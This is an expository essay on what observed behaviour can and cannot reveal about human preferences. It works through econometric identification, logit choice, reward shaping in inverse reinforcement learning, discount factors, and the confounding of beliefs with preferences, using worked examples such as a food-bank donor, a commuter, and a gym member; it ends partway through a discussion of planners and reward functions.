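# Which parts of human preferences can be identified from observed behaviour

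## What it means to identify a preference

Preference identification concerns how much a person's choices can establish about what that person wants. In econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, a preference is identified if unlimited data on those choices, together with stated assumptions, would be consistent with only one possible preference. Economists have long asked this question about the choices of shoppers and voters. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because developers build systems that learn what people want from their behaviour.

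Suppose a woman's AI assistant offers to give £20 of her money to a food bank. She declines, then gives the food bank £20 herself later that day. She is £20 poorer and the food bank £20 richer, just as if she had accepted the offer.

At least six explanations fit. She may get a warm glow from giving, meaning satisfaction from her own act apart from the food bank's gain, which she would not get if the assistant made the gift. She may want to choose for herself what happens to her money, and resent help she did not ask for. She may think that people ought to make gifts in person. She may distrust the assistant and suspect that the money would not reach the food bank. She may give every Friday on her way home, and have declined without much thought. Or she may have wanted a neighbour at the collection table to see her give.

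These are different kinds of thing. Distrust is a belief, habit may involve no reason at all, and the others are preferences about different features of the act. She may also have more than one of them. A faint warm glow with strong distrust, or the reverse, would have led her to do the same thing, so the list of candidates is endless.

### Identification, equivalence and convention

In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) reviews more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics and finds that they share one idea. Let θ be what we want to learn, here perhaps the strength of the woman's warm glow, and let φ be everything an observer could learn from unlimited data of the available kind. A model is the set of assumptions that connects the two, about how people behave and how the observer collected the data. The data identify θ if, given the model, only one value of θ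 is consistent with φ.

Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if the same φ could have arisen under either, and θ is not identified if any such pair exists. Statisticians state the condition as a property of a function. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) starts from the common version, in which each parameter value maps to a probability distribution over the data, and the parameter is identifiable if no two values map to the same distribution. Similarly, two explanations of behaviour are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data in every situation observed. Warm glow and distrust both predict that the woman declines and then gives, but they may predict different behaviour in situations that were not observed.

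Data can also rule out some answers without narrowing them to one, which is called partial identification. In Lewbel's example, an economist knows that families spend an average of 30% of their budget on food and wants to know how much they spend on clothing. The average clothing share must lie between zero and 70%, and more records about food will not narrow that range.

The food bank case allows such a bound. If the woman knew the trip would take fifteen minutes and chose deliberately, then her reasons for giving the money herself were together worth at least fifteen minutes of her time. The bound doesn't show how much of that total came from warm glow, distrust or other reasons.

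A normalisation is a value that the analyst fixes by convention because the data cannot determine it. The usual example is setting one option's utility (a number for how much a person values it) to zero. Lewbel calls a normalisation free when nothing of interest depends on it, so the same normalisation can be free for one use but not for another. If a survey asks people whether they would pay more than some number of dollars for a service, their answers depend on their willingness to pay, which is already in dollars. An analyst who rescales it for convenience will get it wrong.

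Identification comes before estimation, which means computing a value from a limited sample. Suppose the observer has seen the woman refuse the assistant's offer seven times out of ten. Her true refusal rate might be 50% or 90%, and a thousand more offers would allow a close estimate. But they wouldn't show whether warm glow or distrust explains her refusals if both predict the same rate. Solving an identification problem like this requires a different kind of data or an assumption that rules out one of the explanations.

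Even experiments rely on assumptions. Lewbel points out that a randomised trial identifies the effect of a treatment only if, among other things, the participants who dropped out did not differ from those who stayed in ways that matter. So a claim that someone's behaviour shows what they value is incomplete without the data and assumptions behind it. A reader who rejects the assumptions may be able to infer only a range of possible preferences, or nothing.

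### What choices recover: an order

Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938 as an attempt to study consumer choice without any access to people's minds. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the first. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show how much of the theory rests on the single requirement that these revealed preferences not form a cycle.

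Suppose apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for £9. One apple and four loaves would have cost her £6. The next week, apples cost £1 and loaves £2. She buys one apple and four loaves, again for £9, when four apples and one loaf would have cost £6. Each week she chose the more expensive of the two bundles. No utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can fit both purchases.

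Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no circles of this kind, then some continuous, increasing utility function fits all of it. The function can also be concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. This is an early example of a failure of identification, because a concave function fits whenever any reasonable preference does, so such purchases can never show that a shopper's utility is not concave.

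Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the observed choices, but not that only one does. It also assumes that people want more of things. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function fits every possible record, because a shopper who is indifferent between everything could choose at random or by any rule. For example, a woman who cared about nothing could also have declined the assistant's offer and given £20 to a food bank.

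If we assume that she was not totally indifferent, understood her options and chose what she preferred, her behaviour reveals that she ranks giving the money herself at least as high as having the assistant give it, and at least as high as giving nothing. It does not reveal how she ranks the assistant's gift against no gift. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that if a person always picks *a* because they prefer it to both *b* and *c*, their choices leave the order of *b* and *c* open. Not knowing that order causes no problems as long as *a* is available.

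An observer who can choose the questions can do better. Suppose an experimenter offers pair after pair of options and records each choice. Even when an infinite set of answers would identify the subject's preference, estimating it from finitely many answers can still fail. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject always prefers the larger, and the experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If we assume that preferences contain no sudden jumps, the infinite set of answers implies that 1 is at least as good as 0. Yet after any finite number of questions, there is still a preference that fits every answer and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

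Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) prove in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, the later version of this work, that the trouble disappears under fairly mild conditions. The main one is that whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there are options *x′* and *y′*, very close to *x* and *y*, such that *x′* is strictly better than *y′*. This rules out broad regions of indifference. If the questions also cover the options widely enough, any preference that fits the record gets arbitrarily close to the true one as the record grows. The result still holds if the subject makes occasional mistakes, provided she picks the better option more than half the time.

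All this recovers an order, and the utility numbers attached to it are mostly convention. If someone ranks three options, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 300. Such utility is called ordinal. It is unique only up to an increasing transformation, meaning that any relabelling that keeps the order represents the ranking equally well. Ordinal utilities are not useful for decisions under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options with utilities 2 and 4 and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

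Choices between lotteries supply some of the missing information. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero and the unit are normalisations, but her choices determine the proportion. Utility is therefore unique up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant, provided she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, an assumption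 called expected utility.

Even choices over lotteries don't show how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. Two travellers can make identical choices over every lottery between the three cities, even if one finds the worst city unbearable and the best wonderful, while the other finds them all somewhere between bad and quite bad. An assistant that serves a whole household and has to decide whose wish should give way therefore cannot learn from such choices how to weigh one member's gains against another's losses, so somebody has to make that judgement.

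### Choices that vary

Real people do not choose the same thing every time. The standard way of handling this is Daniel McFadden's random utility model, which Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, calls the long-standing workhorse of applied research. Each option has a utility *u* that the analyst tries to recover, plus a random term that varies from one occasion to the next. Under a particular assumption about the distribution of the random terms, the model takes a simple form called logit choice:

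log( P(A) / P(B) ) = ( u(A) − u(B) ) / σ

The left side is the log odds of choosing A over B, and the noise scale σ measures how large the random terms tend to be. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person almost always picks the better option, and as σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss.

Suppose the woman faces the assistant's offer every week for years. She gives the money herself (A) 75% of the time and lets the assistant do it (B) the other 25%. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so a utility difference of 1.10 with a noise scale of 1 fits exactly. So does a difference of 2.20 with a noise scale of 2. She could have a mild preference and choose fairly consistently, or have a preference twice as strong and choose with twice as much noise. Both explanations predict the same 75% and 25% split, so observing her for more weeks can't show which is correct.

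Analysts respond with two normalisations. They set the utility of one option to zero, because adding 5 to both utilities changes no choice, and they set the noise scale to 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, cautions about the second step that a quantity can exist even if it is not identifiable. If the estimate is 1.10 for one person and 2.20 for another, the second person may care twice as much, or she may care equally and be half as noisy.

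A price can sometimes fix the scale. Suppose that giving the money herself begins to cost the woman a bus fare, and measure utility in pounds, so that each pound of fare lowers the utility of A by one. If her preference was worth £1.10 with a noise scale of £1, a fare of £1.10 will bring her down to 50%. If it was worth £2.20 with a noise scale of £2, the same fare will bring her down only to about 63%. Two descriptions that were equivalent at one price come apart at another. (The pound remains a poor unit for comparing people, since it means more to some of them than to others.)

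The randomness in a person's choices can be explained in more than one way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares work in economics and machine learning and finds that the two fields reached the same logit formula from different premises. Economists assume that a person always picks what is best for her at that moment, and that her choices look random because the analyst cannot see everything she sees. Machine learning researchers often derive the formula by giving the agent a direct taste for randomising. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so data on those choices cannot show which is true of her. If she refuses an offer one day, the refusal reflects something she cared about that day on the economists' account, but on the other account it may reflect only her taste for randomising.

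### Why the wrong pick can go unnoticed

Value learning is the project of building AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, demonstrations, comparisons or reports. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls specifying preferences "a hard task", and value learning starts from the idea that inferring them may be easier. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, uses sequences of actions to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state according to how much the agent values it. Developers of language models rely heavily on people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

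*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) questions an earlier assumption, that preferences adequately represent human values. That objection may be right, but the identification problem does not depend on it. Someone who equates values with preferences must still say which of the preferences that fit the data are the person's own.

Machine learning researchers have less experience with this question than one might expect. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that econometricians had to make identification their central concern because they mostly work with choices they did not arrange. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error, have usually controlled the simulator, so they could vary whatever they liked and generate millions of runs, limited mainly by computing power. A system that learns from people's recorded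 choices is in the same position as the econometrician.

Equivalent preferences predict the same behaviour in the situations already observed, so choosing the wrong one doesn't affect predictions for those situations. An assistant that only had to predict the woman's next refusal could do equally well whether it attributed her refusals to warm glow, distrust or habit. The wrong choice causes prediction errors when the situation changes. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst who fixes the wrong value in a normalisation can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in a new environment.

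Economists usually want to know preferences so that they can predict how people would respond to changes in policy or circumstances. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used this to compute how they would respond to other tax rates. Such predictions are only as good as the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences from all those that fit the observed behaviour equally well.

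An assistant's situation changes all the time, often because of the assistant itself. Suppose the woman goes into hospital for a month and cannot give the money herself. The assistant must now decide whether to send it, and her past behaviour doesn't show which she would prefer, even if the assistant predicted every refusal correctly. She would probably be glad of the gift if she used to decline out of habit, but if she declined because she distrusted the assistant, she would probably be angry that it had moved her money while she was ill.

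Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about new environments hold for every preference in the equivalent set. We can therefore answer some practical questions without identifying the full preference.

For any component of a person's preferences that someone hopes to recover, or claims to have recovered, the definitions come down to four questions.

1. Does the component alter some possible choice? If it would leave every choice in every situation as it was, choices cannot identify it. The relative intensity of two people's preferences is a case of this.
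2. Is that choice in the data? The woman's order of the assistant's gift and no gift would show in a choice between those two, and she has never faced it.
3. What else predicts the same choice? The rivals include other preferences, and also beliefs, habits and mistakes.
4. What would exclude the rival? It may be a further observation or it may be an assumption, and in the second case the conclusion holds only for someone who accepts the assumption.

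## Find all the reward functions that fit the same behaviour

The woman's choice about the food bank stood alone, but most behaviour comes in sequences, in which one choice affects later ones. People then take an action partly for what it leads to, so an observer may also mistakenly credit an action with value that belongs to its result, or the other way round. For the standard model of such sequences, mathematicians have worked out exactly which explanations fit the same behaviour.

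### One model in two fields

The model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the person takes action a in state s. It also has a discount factor β, which shrinks future rewards. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a).

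A person who looks ahead compares totals that include the future:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of being in the next state, counting everything that follows, and E averages over the next states that might occur. Put Q in place of utility in the logit formula and we get the probability P(a|s) of each action in each state:

log( P(a|s) / P(b|s) ) = ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ) / σ

Econometricians call this dynamic discrete choice. John Rust developed it in 1987 to explain when Harold Zurcher replaced bus engines. Machine learning researchers reached the same formula through inverse reinforcement learning, starting from the different premise about randomness described earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls the two "the same mathematical object", so identification results from one field hold in the other.

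Machine learning researchers mainly use the model to train agents from demonstrations. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Any reward function that fits the trips is enough to recommend routes on existing roads, but learning what travellers care about requires knowing which of those functions is correct.

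### Counting the unknowns

With n states and k actions, an observer who already knows β, σ and the transition law has n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so each state supplies only k − 1 independent numbers, or n × (k − 1) in all. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that this leaves n unknowns, one for every state. With ten states and three actions, for example, unlimited data provide 20 numbers to determine 30 rewards.

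We can write down all the rewards that fit. Take any function h that attaches a number to each state, and define

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

This works like an advance on wages. The person receives the discounted value h(s′) for heading towards a state and pays it back on arrival. To check that behaviour stays the same, suppose that the value of each state under the new reward is V(s) − h(s). Then

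Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, so the value of every action available in state s falls by the same amount, h(s). The differences between actions don't change, so the choice probabilities don't either. The value of the state also falls by h(s), as we assumed.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change, called reward shaping, in 1999. Cao and colleagues prove that, for logit choice in a fixed environment, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ only by such a change. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

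### The park and the bus

Suppose a commuter can go from home to work through the park or by bus. Her reward function, the park reward, is 2 for being in the park and 0 for everything else. With β = 0.9, setting off for the park has a total value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and taking the bus has a total value of 0. If σ = 1, she goes through the park on about 86% of mornings.

Now let h be 2 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Setting off for the park gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and being in the park loses 2. The new reward function, the departure reward, therefore gives 1.8 for setting off and 0 for being in the park. At home the choice is still between 1.8 and 0, so the probability is still 86%. But setting off now has intrinsic value, whereas under the park reward it had only instrumental value, meaning value that comes from its outcome. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour on ordinary mornings,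 so observing more mornings like these cannot show which is true.

The park reward and the departure reward predict the same behaviour every morning until the council starts closing the park gate without warning. When she sets off for the park, she now gets in half the time and otherwise ends up on the bus. Her employer also offers a bonus worth 1.2 for choosing the bus at home, which she doesn't get if she takes the bus because the gate is locked. Under the park reward, setting off is now worth 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 0.9, less than the bonus, so it predicts that she will usually choose the bus. Under the departure reward, setting off is still worth 1.8, so it predicts that she will usually head for the park.

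Justin Fu and colleagues showed something similar in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot called an "ant", in an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe. One method trained the ant by imitation, and the reward it learned included information about how the ant's body moved. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, that ant failed completely. A second method estimated the shaping term separately and removed it, and with the resulting reward, the ant learned a new crawling gait.

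The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic results and rewards depend only on states. In the commuter's case, the second condition would exclude the departure reward, because that reward attaches to an action. This condition is a serious limitation for studying human values. It rules out the possibility that a person cares about an act apart from its result, as someone with a warm glow does, unless the analyst includes the act in the description of the state.

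### Fixing one reward in each state

Since n unknowns remain, n more facts would determine them. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) supplied these facts by assuming that the analyst already knows the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's model, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its reward comes from the price of a new one.

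*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) goes through the proof. If the anchor's reward is zero, then the formulas above give

V(s) = −σ log P(anchor|s) + β E[V(s′) | anchor]

The observer knows everything in the equation except V, and because β is less than one, only one V solves it. The less often a person takes the anchor, the more valuable the alternatives must be. V gives us the anchor's Q, and the log odds then give Q for every other action. Subtracting β E[V(s′)] from each Q leaves the rewards.

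This procedure fits the behaviour equally well when the anchor's value is wrong. Once the commuter is in the park she can only walk on, so walking on must be the anchor there. Suppose the analyst sets its reward to zero, along with the rewards for choosing and riding the bus. The procedure then returns the departure reward exactly, although she loves the park. The fit is perfect because setting the anchor only selects one reward function from a set that all predict the same behaviour. A false anchor value selects a false reward function, in which the other rewards make up for the error.

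The same could happen in a study of giving. An analyst might use refusing a collector as the anchor and set its reward to zero. If guilt makes the true reward for refusing −1, the estimated reward for giving will be too high by 1. The analyst will also mistake the guilt for a dislike of the street that leads to the collector.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. With σ = 1, an analyst can set each reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probability. The commuter then gets −0.15 for setting off for the park, −1.95 for choosing the bus, and zero afterwards. These rewards give the commuter no reason to look ahead, yet they fit the behaviour on every ordinary morning. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the person as short-sighted in this way.

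*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that the anchor is a normalisation, not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. The anchor excludes no pattern of behaviour, so data on behaviour can never refute it, but the rewards and some predictions depend on it.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers several other conventions that serve the same purpose, including one that makes the rewards in each state add up to zero. These are convenient, but there is no particular reason why a person's rewards should add up to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version based on some evidence. It uses a second dataset that records the outcomes people actually received, and the average outcome in each state fixes the level of the rewards.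 The people in the second dataset must still have the same rewards and behave the same way as those in the first.

Sometimes the situation suggests an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who pay to read fiction in instalments. A reader can stop at any point, and the researchers assumed that stopping brings no further reward, positive or negative. That assumption seems reasonable for a serial, but it would be harder to defend for a person who stops visiting a relative.

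### When the discount factor is unknown

So far the observer has known the person's discount factor, β. Without further assumptions, the observer can't infer β from choices either, because for every value of β some reward function fits the data. Abbring and Daljord (2018) say in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually fix β at a plausible value such as 0.95.

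A better source of information is something that changes a person's future rewards but not her current ones. Economists call the assumption that such a thing exists an exclusion restriction. For example, a textbook's resale price affects a student's rewards only when she sells the book. If news about resale prices strongly affects what students buy today, they must give the future a lot of weight.

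Abbring and Daljord show that a single restriction of this kind does not in general identify β, although many economists had assumed it does. The news changes the value of the future by an amount that depends on β, so more than one β may solve the resulting equation. Leaving aside values very close to one, the restriction narrows β to a finite set. For some problems, such as deciding when to stop or when to replace a machine, the set has only one member.

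An exclusion restriction also has the advantage over an anchor that data can contradict it, because it implies patterns in the choices that the unrestricted model does not. It doesn't replace the anchor, though. Abbring and Daljord derive their main results with the reward of one reference action set to zero.

A model of people who give extra weight to the present needs a second discount parameter. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identification then requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

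### Watching the same preferences in a second environment

An observer can also distinguish the two rewards by looking for behaviour under a different transition law, instead of assuming a reward. One example is the earlier case where the gate is open only half the time, but without the bonus. The park reward predicts that the commuter will set off for the park on 71% of those mornings, while the departure reward still predicts 86%.

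Suppose two people have the same reward function but different transition laws or discount factors, which the observer knows. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two situations differ enough, the people's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant added everywhere. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The behaviour in each environment is consistent with a set of shaped rewards, and identification fails if the two sets share a reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant.

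The unreliable gate does not differ enough from the open one to show whether the commuter loves the park or hates the bus. Suppose she is indifferent to the park but hates the bus, which is worth −2 to her. The gap between her options is still 1.8 with the gate open and 0.9 with it open half the time, exactly as if she loved the park. Both explanations fit both sets of mornings, but they predict different choices if someone offers her a lift worth 0. If she loves the park, she will usually turn down the lift and walk there. If she only hates the bus, she will be indifferent between the lift and the park.

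*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check in advance whether two environments are different enough to identify the reward. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from the two transition laws and discount factors has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The rank was also high enough in a simulated grid of 100 squares where the environments differed only in how often moves went astray.

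They also prove that if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather, then observing any number of people in any number of such environments won't identify the full reward. A commuter who loves sunshine and one who doesn't notice it will behave identically if neither can affect the weather, because the sunshine adds the same amount to every plan. Most human situations contain something of this kind. The gap is often harmless, but it matters when a commuter can choose the weather, for example when deciding whether to move to a sunnier country.

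Narrowing the list of candidate reward functions can help identify the right one. Rolland and colleagues simulated a company that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. Identification required the matrix to have a rank of 799, but its rank was only 552. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. However, this approach cannot find anything the analyst leaves out of the sum. If warm glow is left out, for example, its effects will be attributed to something else.

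All these results also depend on the reward staying the same across environments. That assumption can fail for people, since the council's closures might annoy the commuter so much that she stops liking the park.

### People with different planning horizons

The second environment can differ from the first only in the discount factor, which sets how much weight the person gives to later outcomes. Two doctors might both want a patient in intensive care to recover, but one gives more weight to the next few hours and takes the patient off the ventilator sooner. If the observer knows both discount factors, and the actions affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways, the results of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues again let the observer identify the shared reward up to a constant.

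In practice nobody knows the doctors' discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the case where the observer has to estimate them along with the reward. They assume logit-like behaviour and enough variation to identify the reward if the discount factors were known. If the observer uses the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits, so the observer can tell something is wrong, or exactly one fits, up to a constant, and it may be false.

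In Yao and colleagues' experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. They observed this in examples and did not prove it in general, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they cite it as showing that different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. The method also depends on the doctors wanting the same thing. If one of them removes ventilators early because she cares more about the patient's discomfort, the method will incorrectly treat a difference in values as a difference in patience.

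### Comparing sources of data

These remedies all add information, so it helps to know beforehand what information each kind of data can supply. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) list, for each data source, the changes to the reward function that leave its data unchanged. They call these changes the source's invariances. If every change that leaves source A's data unchanged also leaves source B's data unchanged, then A is at least as informative as B.

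The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment, with the commuter's two rewards as a test. In the rows with noise, people make logit errors and the observer knows the noise scale.

| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward that the data miss | Separates the park reward from the departure reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | No |
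| How often the person takes each action | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its average | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Shaping with the same h in every starting state, and changes to steps that nobody can reach | No |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of journeys | Changes to steps that cannot happen | Yes |

Comparing whole journeys can't distinguish the two rewards, because the walk through the park is worth 1.8 from home under both. The observer can distinguish them by asking the commuter to compare parts of journeys, such as being in the park and being on the bus, regardless of how she got there. Under the park reward, being in the park is worth 2 and being on the bus is worth 0, while under the departure reward both are worth 0.

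Mistakes in people's comparisons can help identify their reward function. If people compared parts of journeys without ever making a mistake, their answers would reveal only a ranking. If mistakes follow a logit model, they become rarer as the gap in reward between two options grows, so the error rate also reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of error would not have the same effect.

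The framework treats uses of a reward function the same way it treats sources of data. A use is safe with a given source if every change to the reward function that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. For example, planning the commuter's best route through an unchanged town is safe with data on how often she takes each action, because shaping never changes which route is best.

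Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, the data may place no limit on the reward of any action whose results have changed. Before the town's closures, setting off for the park had never put the commuter on the bus. Her behaviour therefore gave no evidence of what that would be worth to her, and a learned reward could give it any value.

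If two data sources each rule out reward functions that the other can't, combining them always leaves fewer candidates than either does alone. But within a single environment, most sources leave similar sets of candidates, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### When people change their minds about the future

All of these results assume that the model linking rewards to behaviour is correct. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model of human behaviour can be completely correct. A known weakness is the assumption of a constant discount factor. Experiments suggest that people discount in a way that is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). This weight halves over the first step and then falls more slowly.

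Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit, one step after exercising, has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away is divided by t + 1. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After she joins, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naïve person, who doesn't foresee her change of mind, joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins, and a resolute person joins and sticks to the plan.

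With a constant discount factor, shaping didn't change the best plan in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that this no longer holds without one. Suppose we want the best plan for the person under some constant discount factor. In almost any environment with a limited number of steps, another reward function fits her behaviour equally well but has a different best plan, unless that factor equals the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present.

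In the gym example, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can imply opposite best plans. Consider a second naïve woman, who gets a reward of 1 from joining because she likes being a member, loses 1 by exercising, and gets no later benefit from exercise. At the front desk, joining is worth 1 to her, and once she has joined, exercise is worth −1. These totals are the same as the first woman's, so both women join and go home equally often. But with a constant discount factor of 0.9, the first woman's best plan is to exercise, since −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and the second woman's is to go home. An assistant could not learn from either woman's behaviour whether to book her a session, however long it watched.

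## Separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes

The unreliable gate made it possible to distinguish the commuter's two reward functions only because she knew about the closures. If she hadn't known, she would have kept setting off for the park under either reward function. People's behaviour depends on what they want, what they believe and how well they turn the two into a plan, and an observer usually sees none of these directly.

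### What a bet reveals

Suppose an ice-cream seller can choose between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it stays dry, and she takes the bet on rain. She may think the two equally likely but value the money more on a rainy day, when she sells nothing. If £10 is worth 2 to her in the rain and 1 in the dry, the bet on rain is worth ½ × 2 = 1 and the bet on dry weather is worth ½ × 1 = ½. Or she may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather and value £10 at 1.5 either way. The bets are then worth ⅔ × 1.5 = 1 and ⅓ × 1.5 = ½, the same as before.

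Her choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the value of the prize. If value rises in proportion to the stake, offering her larger or smaller bets won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same choice at every stake. If she makes logit errors, both also predict the same errors.

We can tell which explanation is right if we know either her beliefs or her values. If we know that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, her bets show that money is worth twice as much to her in the rain. If we know that money is worth the same to her in either weather, her bets show that she thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather.

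Unknown beliefs make the problem much larger when choices come in sequences. In the earlier example with ten states and three actions, the person's expectations about what happens next add nine unknown probabilities for each of the 30 pairs of state and action, or 270 in all. Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

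An analyst who assumes that people's beliefs are correct can mistake a false belief for a preference. Suppose the woman values the food bank's £20 at 2, gets no warm glow from giving, and wrongly thinks that only half of the assistant's transfers arrive. Accepting the offer is then worth 1 to her, and giving the money herself is worth 2. An analyst who knows that every transfer arrives, and assumes she knows it too, will conclude that giving the money herself is worth an extra 1 to her.

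Sometimes researchers know more about a person's goal than about their beliefs, so they can assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also restricted the form the beliefs could take. They could then infer from the serves how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. The assumption about rewards is plausible for professionals, but if a player also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, researchers using this method would mistake that enjoyment for overconfidence in those serves.

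### Every reward function fits

People also make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know which mistakes they make faces a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the output of a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns an action for every state. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the resulting behaviour, then

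p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π perfectly and wants to find the reward function R. But a planner that returns π whatever its input will turn any reward function into π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

Three pairs of planner and reward function fit anything a person does:

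| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most wants |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

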